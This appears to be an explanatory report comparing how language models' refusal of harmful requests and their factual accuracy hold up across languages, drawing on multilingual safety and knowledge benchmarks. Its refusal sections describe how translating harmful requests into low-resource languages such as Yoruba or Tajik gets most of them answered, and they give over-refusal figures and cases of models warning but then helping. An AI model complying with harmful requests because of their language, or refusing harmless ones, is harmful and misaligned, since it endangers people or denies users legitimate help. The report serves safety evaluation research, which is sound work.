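# Refusal and factual reliability across languages in AI models

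## What refusal and factual reliability are, and how languages can share them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer in dozens of languages, although many of them learned mainly from English text. What a model learned in English carries over unevenly to its other languages. A model that declines an English request for bomb-making instructions will usually decline the same request in Thai. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, helped with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English and 10% in Thai. But answers about public rules often change with the language of the question. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 60 prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment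 insurance and its coverage". When the models settled on a single country, they tended to give American rules in English and Chinese rules in Chinese. A Chinese speaker who has lost a job in Germany could therefore get rules that don't apply there.

The contrast between refusal and factual reliability needs qualifying on both sides. Refusal weakens sharply in languages that a model handles poorly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B helped with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, a West African language. Factual answers have improved so much that the strongest models of late 2026 score almost as well on general exams in Yoruba as in English. The open question is therefore mainly about local facts, which are true of one place or documented mainly in one language, such as a tenancy rule or whether a regional health rumour is true.

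### How a model comes to answer in many languages

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal settings to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of this text is usually English, though the share varies. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 89.7% for Meta's Llama 2 and 31.3% for BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model. For the later Llama 3, Wang and Suresh cite a mix of 15.6 trillion tokens, of which languages other than English together made up about 8%. That is still more than a trillion tokens, which may be plenty for learning the grammar of a major language but very little for learning the rules of a particular housing office.

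After pretraining, a model continues text, and nothing in that task favours declining a request. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to act as an assistant (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). Developers show it examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge replies and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Models learn to refuse mainly at this stage, whereas they learn most facts in pretraining. Post-training also leans towards English, since developers often create examples in other languages by translating English ones.

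A model processes text in a series of stages called layers (one 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma has 48). At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers, called its activation, from which the next layer computes a new list. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that recur whenever the model is processing a particular concept. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the same internal patterns for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These activated a pattern for largeness, which later processing turned into a word in the language of the question. The proportion of patterns shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The sharing seems to be greatest in the middle layers, and Harrasse,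 Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found it even in a model trained without any English.

If a model uses the same internal concept for several languages, a response it learns to associate with that concept in English should also appear in the others. Researchers use the term cross-lingual transfer when something a model learned in one language affects how it handles another.

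### Defining and measuring the two behaviours

Refusal here means that a model declines to help with a request it judges harmful. Researchers usually measure it by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model helps with, so a lower rate is safer. Over-refusal means that the model declines a harmless request, such as one for advice on killing weeds.

Refusal differs from abstention, which is saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the two can look much alike. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined a harmless one about "Michael Batkin", a name it had no information on.

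Factual reliability is how often a model's factual answers are correct, with confident errors counting against the model. If two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, but one abstains on the remaining 30 while the other makes up answers, the one that abstains is more reliable.

Cross-lingual consistency means giving the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every language is wrong but perfectly consistent. Published measures treat such shared mistakes differently, and their names don't always make this clear. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, divide the number of facts a model gets right in both English and another language by the number it gets right in at least one of them. If a model knows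 80 facts in English and 40 of those same facts in Greek, its consistency is 40/80, or 50%. This is the highest score possible with those totals, so a low score may only reflect weaker Greek. Shared mistakes add nothing to this score. The transfer score in Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, instead compares error rates for facts about a country in that country's own language and in other languages. A model gets the highest score whenever the two rates are equal, even if both are high.

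A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Aggarwal and colleagues class English, Chinese, French and Japanese as high-resource. They put Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, in a middle group with Russian, Arabic and Greek, and put Thai and Swahili in the lowest group. Refusal rates can differ widely between low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused nine in ten harmful requests in Thai and fewer than two in ten in Yoruba.

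### Recognition, disposition and knowledge

A good answer can depend on recognition, a disposition and knowledge, and each can fail separately. Recognition means that the model's internal activity reflects what the user wants, e.g. that a question about cleaning products is really about making poison gas. A disposition is a general tendency to respond in a certain way, such as refusing, hedging or deferring. Knowledge is specific content, such as the number to dial for an ambulance in Seoul.

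To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognize the harm and be disposed to decline. It can decline to explain how to make a nerve agent without knowing any of the chemistry. Wang and colleagues point out that a model has to identify harm before anything can trigger a refusal. A high compliance rate in Yoruba could therefore mean that the model has no tendency to refuse in Yoruba, or that it has one but doesn't recognize the request as harmful, and the rate alone can't show which.

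Answering the unemployment question well requires all three. The model has to recognize that the answer depends on a country the user has not named. It needs a tendency to ask which country, or at least to state its assumption, and it needs to know that country's rules. A good disposition can partly make up for missing knowledge, because a model that abstains does less damage than one that guesses.

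Anthropic's explanation for invented answers is that Claude declines to answer by default, but internal activity that marks a name as familiar switches this default off. Sometimes, when a name is familiar but Claude has no other information about the person, it makes something up. If the same thing happens between languages, a name that is well known from English text could stop a model from declining to answer in Swahili, even when it cannot retrieve the fact in Swahili.

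Comparing refusal with factual recall is thus somewhat lopsided, since it compares one disposition with a very large collection of separate items. Another disposition, such as abstaining, would be a closer comparison for refusal. Several of the explanations below depend on this difference between a disposition and a collection of items.

### Four candidate explanations

One explanation concerns the final step, where the model turns internal content into words. On this wording account, refusal acts on concepts that languages share, and once the model's activity indicates harm, almost any apology in the right language will do. Recall is harder because the model must produce one particular name in the spelling and script of the target language. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that reaches "London" internally and then fails to write "Londres" in Spanish. If the wording account is right, the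 correct answer should often be detectable in the middle layers when the written answer is wrong. Errors should also be most common for names that change between languages, and letting the model reply in English should correct many of them.

On the same account, a "refusal direction" computed in one language should control refusal in another if the two languages share the relevant concepts. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones. However, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that directions from Bashkir and Tajik were too weak or noisy to work reliably in any language. Sharing seems to require safety training to have worked in the language first. The wording account also does little to explain errors on the unemployment question, where a model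 may write faultless Chinese but describe a real insurance system from the wrong country.

The exposure account starts instead from how much training refusal and each fact receive. Refusal is a single tendency, which post-training reinforces through requests on many different subjects. Learning the capital of Canada, however, doesn't help a model learn the capital of Chad, so each fact needs its own exposure, perhaps in each language. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) defines compartmentalization as a model learning the same content separately for each form in which it appears. In the paper's worst case, a language that supplies a fraction ε of the training text gets no help from the rest, and the model could need 1/ε times as much text to learn as much in that language. For a language with 1% of the text, that is 100 times as much.

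The exposure account predicts that a model's recall of a fact in Persian will rise with how often Persian text mentions it. Any facts that carry over from English should be ones that English text repeats often, and facts about locally known people should carry over least. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, found a similar pattern when they removed chosen facts from a model's Persian training text. The account also predicts that other dispositions will transfer between languages about as easily as refusal does. It would be much less convincing if hedging or abstaining varied widely between languages.

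The wording and exposure accounts can predict the same wrong answer. Under the wording account, the model had the fact but lost it before answering, while under the exposure account, the fact was never available in that language. Each account could be true of different facts, and measurements of the model's middle layers can in principle show which one applies in a given case.

Some of the contrast may also come from the scoring. In a typical refusal test, a judge marks each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and many models score close to the maximum. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, gets a perfect score, whereas no single stock reply is right for every question in a factual test. When refusal rates are this high, the same change can look small or large depending on which rate is reported. Between English and Thai, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate falls from about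 98% to 90%, while its compliance rate rises more than fivefold.

Factual tests can also distort results. Oji and colleagues found that transfer from English to Persian looked much better on a multiple-choice test when the wrong options were easy to rule out than when they were harder. If measurement accounts for much of the contrast, the contrast should shrink once tests include borderline requests, penalise over-refusal and use facts that the model recalls almost perfectly in English. Scoring seems less likely to explain why a chatbot would switch from American to Chinese law.

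The remaining explanation is that the right answer about laws and local customs depends on the place. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, distinguish universal knowledge, such as how much of the human body is water, from knowledge that ought to differ, such as the emergency telephone number. A model that learned "911" from American text and gives that number to someone in Athens is wrong because it has carried its knowledge across languages. Refusing to help build a bomb, however, is right in both Athens and Chicago, so carrying that response across languages only helps.

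If this local-answer account is right, naming the country in the question should remove much of the error in any language, provided the model has learned the local rule. Methods that bring a model's languages closer together should help with universal questions and hurt with local ones. Han and colleagues found roughly this trade-off with four such methods in six languages. Refusal should also show the effect when the harm in a request depends on local law, as with a question about buying cannabis.

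A user's language does give some information about where they live. Most people who write in Korean live in Korea, so a model that assumes they are there will often be correct, though it will fail emigrants in particular. Consistency across languages is hard to interpret when a user asks for the emergency number without naming a country, because identical answers may only mean that the model has given everybody one country's number. If the user names South Korea, the answer should be the same in English and in Korean.

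## Tests of refusal with harmful requests in many languages

Researchers usually test refusal across languages by translating a fixed set of harmful English requests and collecting a model's answers in each language. A classifier or a person then labels each answer as a refusal or not. Because the requests are the same in every language, differences in the results should come from how the model handles each language.

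Wang and colleagues built their test set, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to translate harmful requests from three English collections into 13 other languages. To check the translations, they translated them back into English and compared them with the originals. They also translated the models' answers into English before giving them to WildGuard, an openly available classifier that labels an answer as a refusal or as compliance.

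Errors can enter at every step. A poor translation can make a dangerous request harmless or meaningless, so the model has nothing to refuse. If a test's only labels are refusal and compliance, it will count a nonsensical answer as compliance. Translating the answer may hide the problem if the software turns garbled text into fluent English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, uses three labels, and a native speaker checked some of the automatic judgements.

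### Small open models

Wang and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024 on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. The table gives compliance rates for eight of these languages.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| German | 1.4% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Arabic | 3.8% | 6.1% | 16.3% |
| Chinese | 3.1% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
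| Thai | 4.5% | 10.0% | 21.0% |
| Japanese | 5.4% | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| Korean | 7.9% | 29.2% | 23.4% |
| Yoruba | 56.6% | 82.9% | 74.0% |

All three models did far worse in Yoruba than in any other language. Gemma 2 9B, the safest of them in English, helped with about 2 of the 572 requests in English and about 324 in Yoruba.

Among the other languages, the amount of available text does not fully explain how often the models complied. All three complied more often in Japanese than in Thai, even though Japanese has more text available. Japanese makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and Thai makes up less than 1%, according to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026).

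Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so its result could have been specific to it. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova translated the same requests into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and gave them to Qwen2.5 14B. This larger model helped with 4.9% of the requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The order roughly follows the languages' scores for digital resources on a scale from 0 to 5, where English scores 5, Belarusian 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1. The number of native speakers is a poor guide, since Yoruba has about 47 million and Belarusian about 5 million.

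A close relationship to a better-resourced language doesn't guarantee protection either. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet, which may keep the model from applying what it learned from Persian text. The model did much better in Belarusian, which is close to Russian and shares its alphabet. With so few languages, though, it is hard to separate the effect of having a close relative from the effect of the amount of text in each language.

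Ivanova, who is fluent in Russian and has a background in Turkish and Farsi, reviewed all the translations by hand. Widespread mistranslation is therefore unlikely to explain rates near 90%, though a native speaker of Bashkir or Tajik could have caught more errors. The scoring probably overstates the danger somewhat, because Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24%, while the attack success rate, which normally counts only answers containing harmful help, was 16%.

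Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and also measured refusals of harmless requests. This matters because a model that understands a language poorly might treat all requests alike. On average, the same three small models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests to some extent. Gemma 2 9B refused the most harmful requests in the low-resource group, at 70.3%, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8%.

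The judge in this test was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It agreed with human auditors on 92.5% of 600 examples, and its errors were more often false refusals than missed ones. The choice of judge can matter even in major languages. For Llama 3.1 8B in the ten high-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues report a refusal rate of 83.5%, whereas the figures from Wang and colleagues for the same languages average about 93%. Other differences in set-up may have contributed. The gap of about ten points is much smaller than the drop in Yoruba, but larger than most of the differences between European languages in either test.

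### Stronger models

In 2023, Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4, then the best available model, and found that harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites this result.

Some open models now refuse nearly every harmful request in such tests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated versions of 200 harmful English requests in 60 languages. Some versions are translations, and others are localised, meaning that they refer to a group, event or institution from the place where people speak the language. The first three columns of figures give the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely, and the last gives over-refusal.

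| Model | English originals | Translated | Localised | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
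| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

English results poorly predict results in other languages. Olmo, an open American model, gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated requests, while Llama 3.3 70B did worst in English. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the translated versions also reword the originals and substitute new examples of the harmful thing.

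An average over 60 languages can also hide a bad failure in one of them. A model that answered 24% of requests unsafely in one language and none in the other 59 would average 0.4%, the figure for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. Gemma 4 31B varied about this much between languages in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which tested ten models that could look things up with a tool and examined the answers they gave to harmful requests without using it. Between 1.7% and 24.5% of Gemma's answers were harmful, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria.

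Models can give few harmful answers in a language simply because they handle it poorly. In the same tests, smaller models refused only 65.5% of requests in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. Few of their other answers were harmful, partly because the models often couldn't understand the request or write a useful reply. A more fluent successor that was no more likely to refuse could give many more harmful answers.

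A low compliance rate can also be misleading if the model over-refuses, meaning that it rejects harmless requests too. GPT-OSS 20B answered almost no harmful requests, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. The newer 8B version of Apertus, an openly developed Swiss model, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of translated requests, down from 10.1% for the earlier version, but its over-refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Some of that improvement in safety may come from refusing more requests that resemble harmful ones, whether or not they are harmful.

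The true over-refusal rates are probably lower than these. Neuwinger and colleagues made the harmless requests by taking harmful ones and replacing the dangerous words with innocent ones. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened request still sounded dangerous, so a model may be reasonable to refuse it. The rates also depend heavily on the set of requests. Qwen3.5 27B refused 3.5% of the harmless requests in this set and 17.0% in a second set built by the same method.

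Developers of closed models publish some results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners for work on cyber defence, Anthropic reports results in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi. The results hardly differed between languages. The share of harmful requests that the model answered harmlessly, either by refusing or by steering the user to something safe, ranged from 97.53% in Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi, with English at 97.64%. The model refused between 0.03% and 0.08% of harmless requests.

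Subject matter made far more difference than language. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately in more than 25% of conversations about illegal and controlled drugs, compared with less than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

Of the seven languages, Opus 4.6 was least safe in English. It gave harmful answers to 1.63% of harmful requests in English, compared with 0.29% in Arabic. It also refused fewer harmless requests in English (0.39%) than in Arabic (1.09%). The pattern in Hindi was similar to that in Arabic. The model seems to have been a little more cautious about all requests in Arabic and Hindi, which improves its score on harmful requests even if it is no better at recognizing harm.

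Anthropic tested the later Claude Fable 5.1 in the same seven languages but reported only combined results. The model answered harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation, and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. The difference of almost five points is about nine times the gap between the highest and lowest languages for Mythos Preview. Part of the shortfall is due to strict grading, since answers that discouraged drug use could still count as harmful if they contained practical detail.

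A pooled rate is weak evidence about any one language. If all seven languages carried equal weight, 94.67% would be compatible with perfect results in six and 63% in the seventh. The even results for Mythos Preview make such a gap unlikely, but only for languages like these seven, none of which is low-resource. The set excludes Yoruba, Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, along with the other languages in which small models fail most often. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on a harder set of requests, but only in English.

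Independent tests of other companies' models give similar results for major languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in every condition, across English, Spanish and Chinese. In *LSR* (2026), however, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test used only 14 requests, so one changed answer moves a rate by seven points and the exact rates are unreliable, but the drop from English is too large for one or two answers to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a cheaper model from 2025, and its results may not apply to Google's best models of late 2026.

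### Where automatic judges and people disagree

Most of these figures depend on automatic judges, which few researchers can check in many languages. A group of national AI safety institutes and other government bodies was unusually well placed to do so. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that Singapore's institute led with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The group tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

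The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations. A third language model evaluated the answers, and then people from the institutes did the same. Where the evaluations differed, the human one counted.

The main measure was acceptability, the share of answers that were safe and relevant. This differs from a refusal rate because some prompts were harmless, and a helpful answer to those was acceptable. One model averaged 85.1% across the languages and the other 73.7%, but the report doesn't identify which was which. Acceptability tended to be slightly lower in other languages than in English, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, but all stayed within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result.

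Results sometimes differed more between the two models than between languages. In Kiswahili, the models' results were up to 31 percentage points apart in some categories. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The automatic judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. The disagreement in Japanese is as large as the gaps between languages that such a test is meant to detect, so a study that relied on the automatic judge alone could report a gap between Japanese and English that came mostly from the judging.

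Human and automatic judgments differed most often on answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. Accepting such answers makes models look safer than they are. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the sample would need. The automatic judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the test.

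A classifier that looks for an explicit refusal may also count some refusals as compliance. When refusing in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, some answers only advised against the plan or described a legal alternative.

The institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither of the existing labels. For example, when asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, one model invented a film career for him, switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The institutes warn that most results come from a single run and that few people reviewed each language. Annotators sometimes changed their own verdict when they saw the same prompt again.

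### Harm that only a local would recognise

Harmful requests translated from English into a language such as Hausa test whether a model recognises the harms that English-speaking researchers thought of. They leave out local harms, such as regional slurs, coded names for armed groups and dangerous products sold only in one region. Lemofouet and colleagues found this weakness throughout the literature, along with fewer safety tests for African languages than for those of other regions.

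Refusal is harder to separate from factual knowledge when harms are local, because a model may need local knowledge to refuse. To refuse a request that uses a local slur, for example, it has to recognize the word as a slur. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hausa case from Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which a model presented toxic local products as safe for people. A stronger tendency to refuse would have helped little, because the model seems not to have recognized the products as toxic.

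Translating a request can change whether it is harmful. Canada's institute reviewed the joint exercise's Cantonese answers as they would apply to people from Hong Kong living in Canada. One prompt meant to test copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016. Refusing it might be right in another country but would be over-refusal in Canada. This fits the local-answer account, which predicts that refusal should vary by place when the harm depends on local law, though it is a single example.

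Repairing translated tests takes considerable work. *IndoSafety* (2025), a safety test for Indonesian languages, checked 100 translated items from two sources for accuracy, fluency and cultural relevance. One source read badly in Indonesian. Do-Not-Answer, an English set of risky questions, read better but kept referring to people and things from outside Indonesia. *IndoSafety* corrected the language and replaced the foreign references with Indonesian ones.

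In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, seven of the eight models did slightly or clearly better on localised requests than on translated ones, although some failures appeared only in the localised versions. The method may explain the good results. The language model Gemma 4 31B wrote the lists of local groups, events and institutions, and another model checked them, so the lists contain local references that language models already know. They would leave out harms known only to local people, which models are most likely to miss.

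Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers adapt questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The speakers first corrected a machine translation of each question, then rewrote it in terms that people in their community would use, keeping the harmful intent. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, pairs a literal and a localised version of the same request, so a difference in how a model responds to the two should come from the local wording.

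The researchers considered automatic judges too unreliable in these languages, so they instead calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. They tested four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localised ones. Localisation made almost no difference, but the probabilities were so close to zero that they could hardly have fallen further.

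Oppong and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases is too strong. A model can refuse in words that are not on the list, or in another language, and native speakers saw the models switch languages often. The table of probabilities also has no English row, so it doesn't show how high the probabilities would be for requests that the models reliably refuse. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, small Llama and Qwen models refused around 30% of harmful requests across six low-resource languages, including Swahili and Amharic. Do-Not-Answer contains different requests, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between 30% and 1%.

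### Missing the harm or failing to act on it

Oppong and colleagues also examined the models' activations to find out whether the models missed the harm or recognised it but did not refuse. They computed the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests in English, known as the refusal direction, and did the same in each African language. They then measured how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language. A value of 100% would mean that all of it reappeared, 0% would mean that none did, and a negative value would mean that the difference pointed the opposite way.

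The figure was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. In Hausa it ranged from about -4% to 1% in the three models with published figures. The main exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27% for literal requests and 28% for localised ones. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

Within each language, the literal and localised versions produced almost identical differences, with a similarity between 0.95 and 0.996 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The researchers take this to suggest that the models grasp the harmful idea but don't connect it to refusal. But the results could look this similar even if the models understood neither version. Two versions of a question in Twi, for example, share their subject and many of their words, and the researchers compared both with the same harmless Twi requests.

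Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence that models often detect the harm. They scored each request by how far the model's activation lay along a direction computed from ten high-resource languages. In most languages, including those where the model seldom refused, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. The model may therefore detect harm in low-resource languages, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

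A weak signal could also explain the small positive values in LoDNA, since harmful requests can still score above harmless ones when most of the difference is gone. It doesn't explain the negative values, such as those for Swahili in Mistral and Qwen2.5. The two groups used different requests, and Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone. They also warn that the models break Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the activations for reasons unrelated to safety.

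The native speakers' notes suggest that models sometimes understand a harmful request and still answer it, and sometimes don't understand it at all. Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it evidently understood the request. Qwen2.5 often produced corrupted script in Amharic, so it more likely lacked basic understanding. AfriqueQwen, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, frequently helped with harmful requests in English too, so its unsafe answers in Twi may have little to do with refusals failing to carry over from English.

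## Tests that ask the same factual question in many languages

Researchers test factual reliability across languages much as they test refusal, by giving a model the same questions in each language and comparing the scores. The results depend heavily on where the questions come from. On general exams translated from English, the best models now score similarly across languages. Other tests use facts about one country or facts documented mainly in one language, and on the latter even good recent models lose accuracy when the language of the question changes.

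### General exams

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives results for four Claude models in 15 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows five of the languages, with the models listed from most to least capable.

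| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In Yoruba, Fable 5.2 loses 1.5% of its English score and Haiku 5.5 loses 13%. The choice of model therefore matters much more to a Yoruba speaker than to a Spanish speaker.

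The figures may slightly overstate how well the models perform. Anthropic ran the exam at the highest setting for reasoning effort, which many users won't choose. It also left out questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, which made up as much as 1.7% of the questions behind a score. If Anthropic had excluded 1.7% of the questions in Yoruba and none in English, and Fable 5.2 would have got all the excluded questions wrong, the Yoruba figure would fall from 98.5% to about 96.8%, which is still close to English.

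Other exams show similar progress. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on a harder exam in 29 languages, including Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof. They asked each model every question ten times in English and ten times in each other language. They plotted the share of correct answers in the other languages against the share in English, and used the slope of the best-fitting line through zero as the transfer score. A score of 0.93 means that if a model always answers a question correctly in English, it should answer it correctly about 93% of the time in the other languages.

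The median slope rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for newer ones, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on a set of school maths problems. However, the researchers sorted the models partly by how well they fitted each line, so some recent models ended up in the "older" group, including Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder exam. The 0.93 therefore describes the recent models that had improved, and a typical recent model may do worse.

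Averages over many models can also exaggerate the gap between languages. Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, gave eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian and graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The average score was 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. One model, Aya Expanse, accounts for about half of each drop. It often wrote in Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh, and its score fell from 82.3% in English to 15.7% in Kazakh. Five models trained mainly on English, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, lost only four or five points on average.

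Good results on a translated exam are weak evidence that a model knows local facts, because the exam contains few of them. For example, one question in the exam that Bajpai and colleagues used asks for the name of a condition in which a person has cells from two different fertilised eggs. The answer, chimaerism, is the same everywhere, and biology textbooks in many languages explain it. An exam written in English is unlikely to include a question about the notice period for tenants in Lagos, and translating the exam into Yoruba doesn't add one. The multiple-choice format also makes the exam easier, since a model only has to pick the right answer from a list.

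*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) measured how much scores depend on whether questions are written locally or translated from English. Native speakers of 31 languages, including English, wrote 500 questions per language about topics well known locally but not worldwide, and human translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages. A single model's scores on the two sets could differ by as much as 22 points in the same language. The translated questions gave higher scores in some languages and lower scores in others. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so a translated test may be good enough for choosing between two models, but it is a poor guide to how well either model knows a particular place.

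### American misconceptions in Basque

When a test is translated, questions that depend on place usually still refer to the place the original writers had in mind. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 English questions that invite common false answers, such as that an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms. Many of the questions concern the United States. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) presents professional translations of the whole set into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The translations keep the American subject matter so that the questions are the same in every language.

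On average, six open models with post-training answered truthfully 76.5% of the time in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque. Basque has the least text of the five languages and is unrelated to the others. The drop varied greatly between models. Gemma 2 27B fell from 84.0% in English to 73.1% in Basque, and Llama 3.1 8B from 71.0% to 40.6%.

The researchers also compared 288 universal questions, such as why chameleons change colour, with 529 that depend on a place or time, such as whether it is illegal to burn the flag in the United States. The models did substantially better on the universal questions, and some came close to 90%. The gap appeared in English as well as in the other languages, so it doesn't show that place-dependent knowledge transfers poorly between languages. The American questions may just be harder. The result suggests that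 a test of only universal questions would overstate how reliable a model is on the mix of questions people ask.

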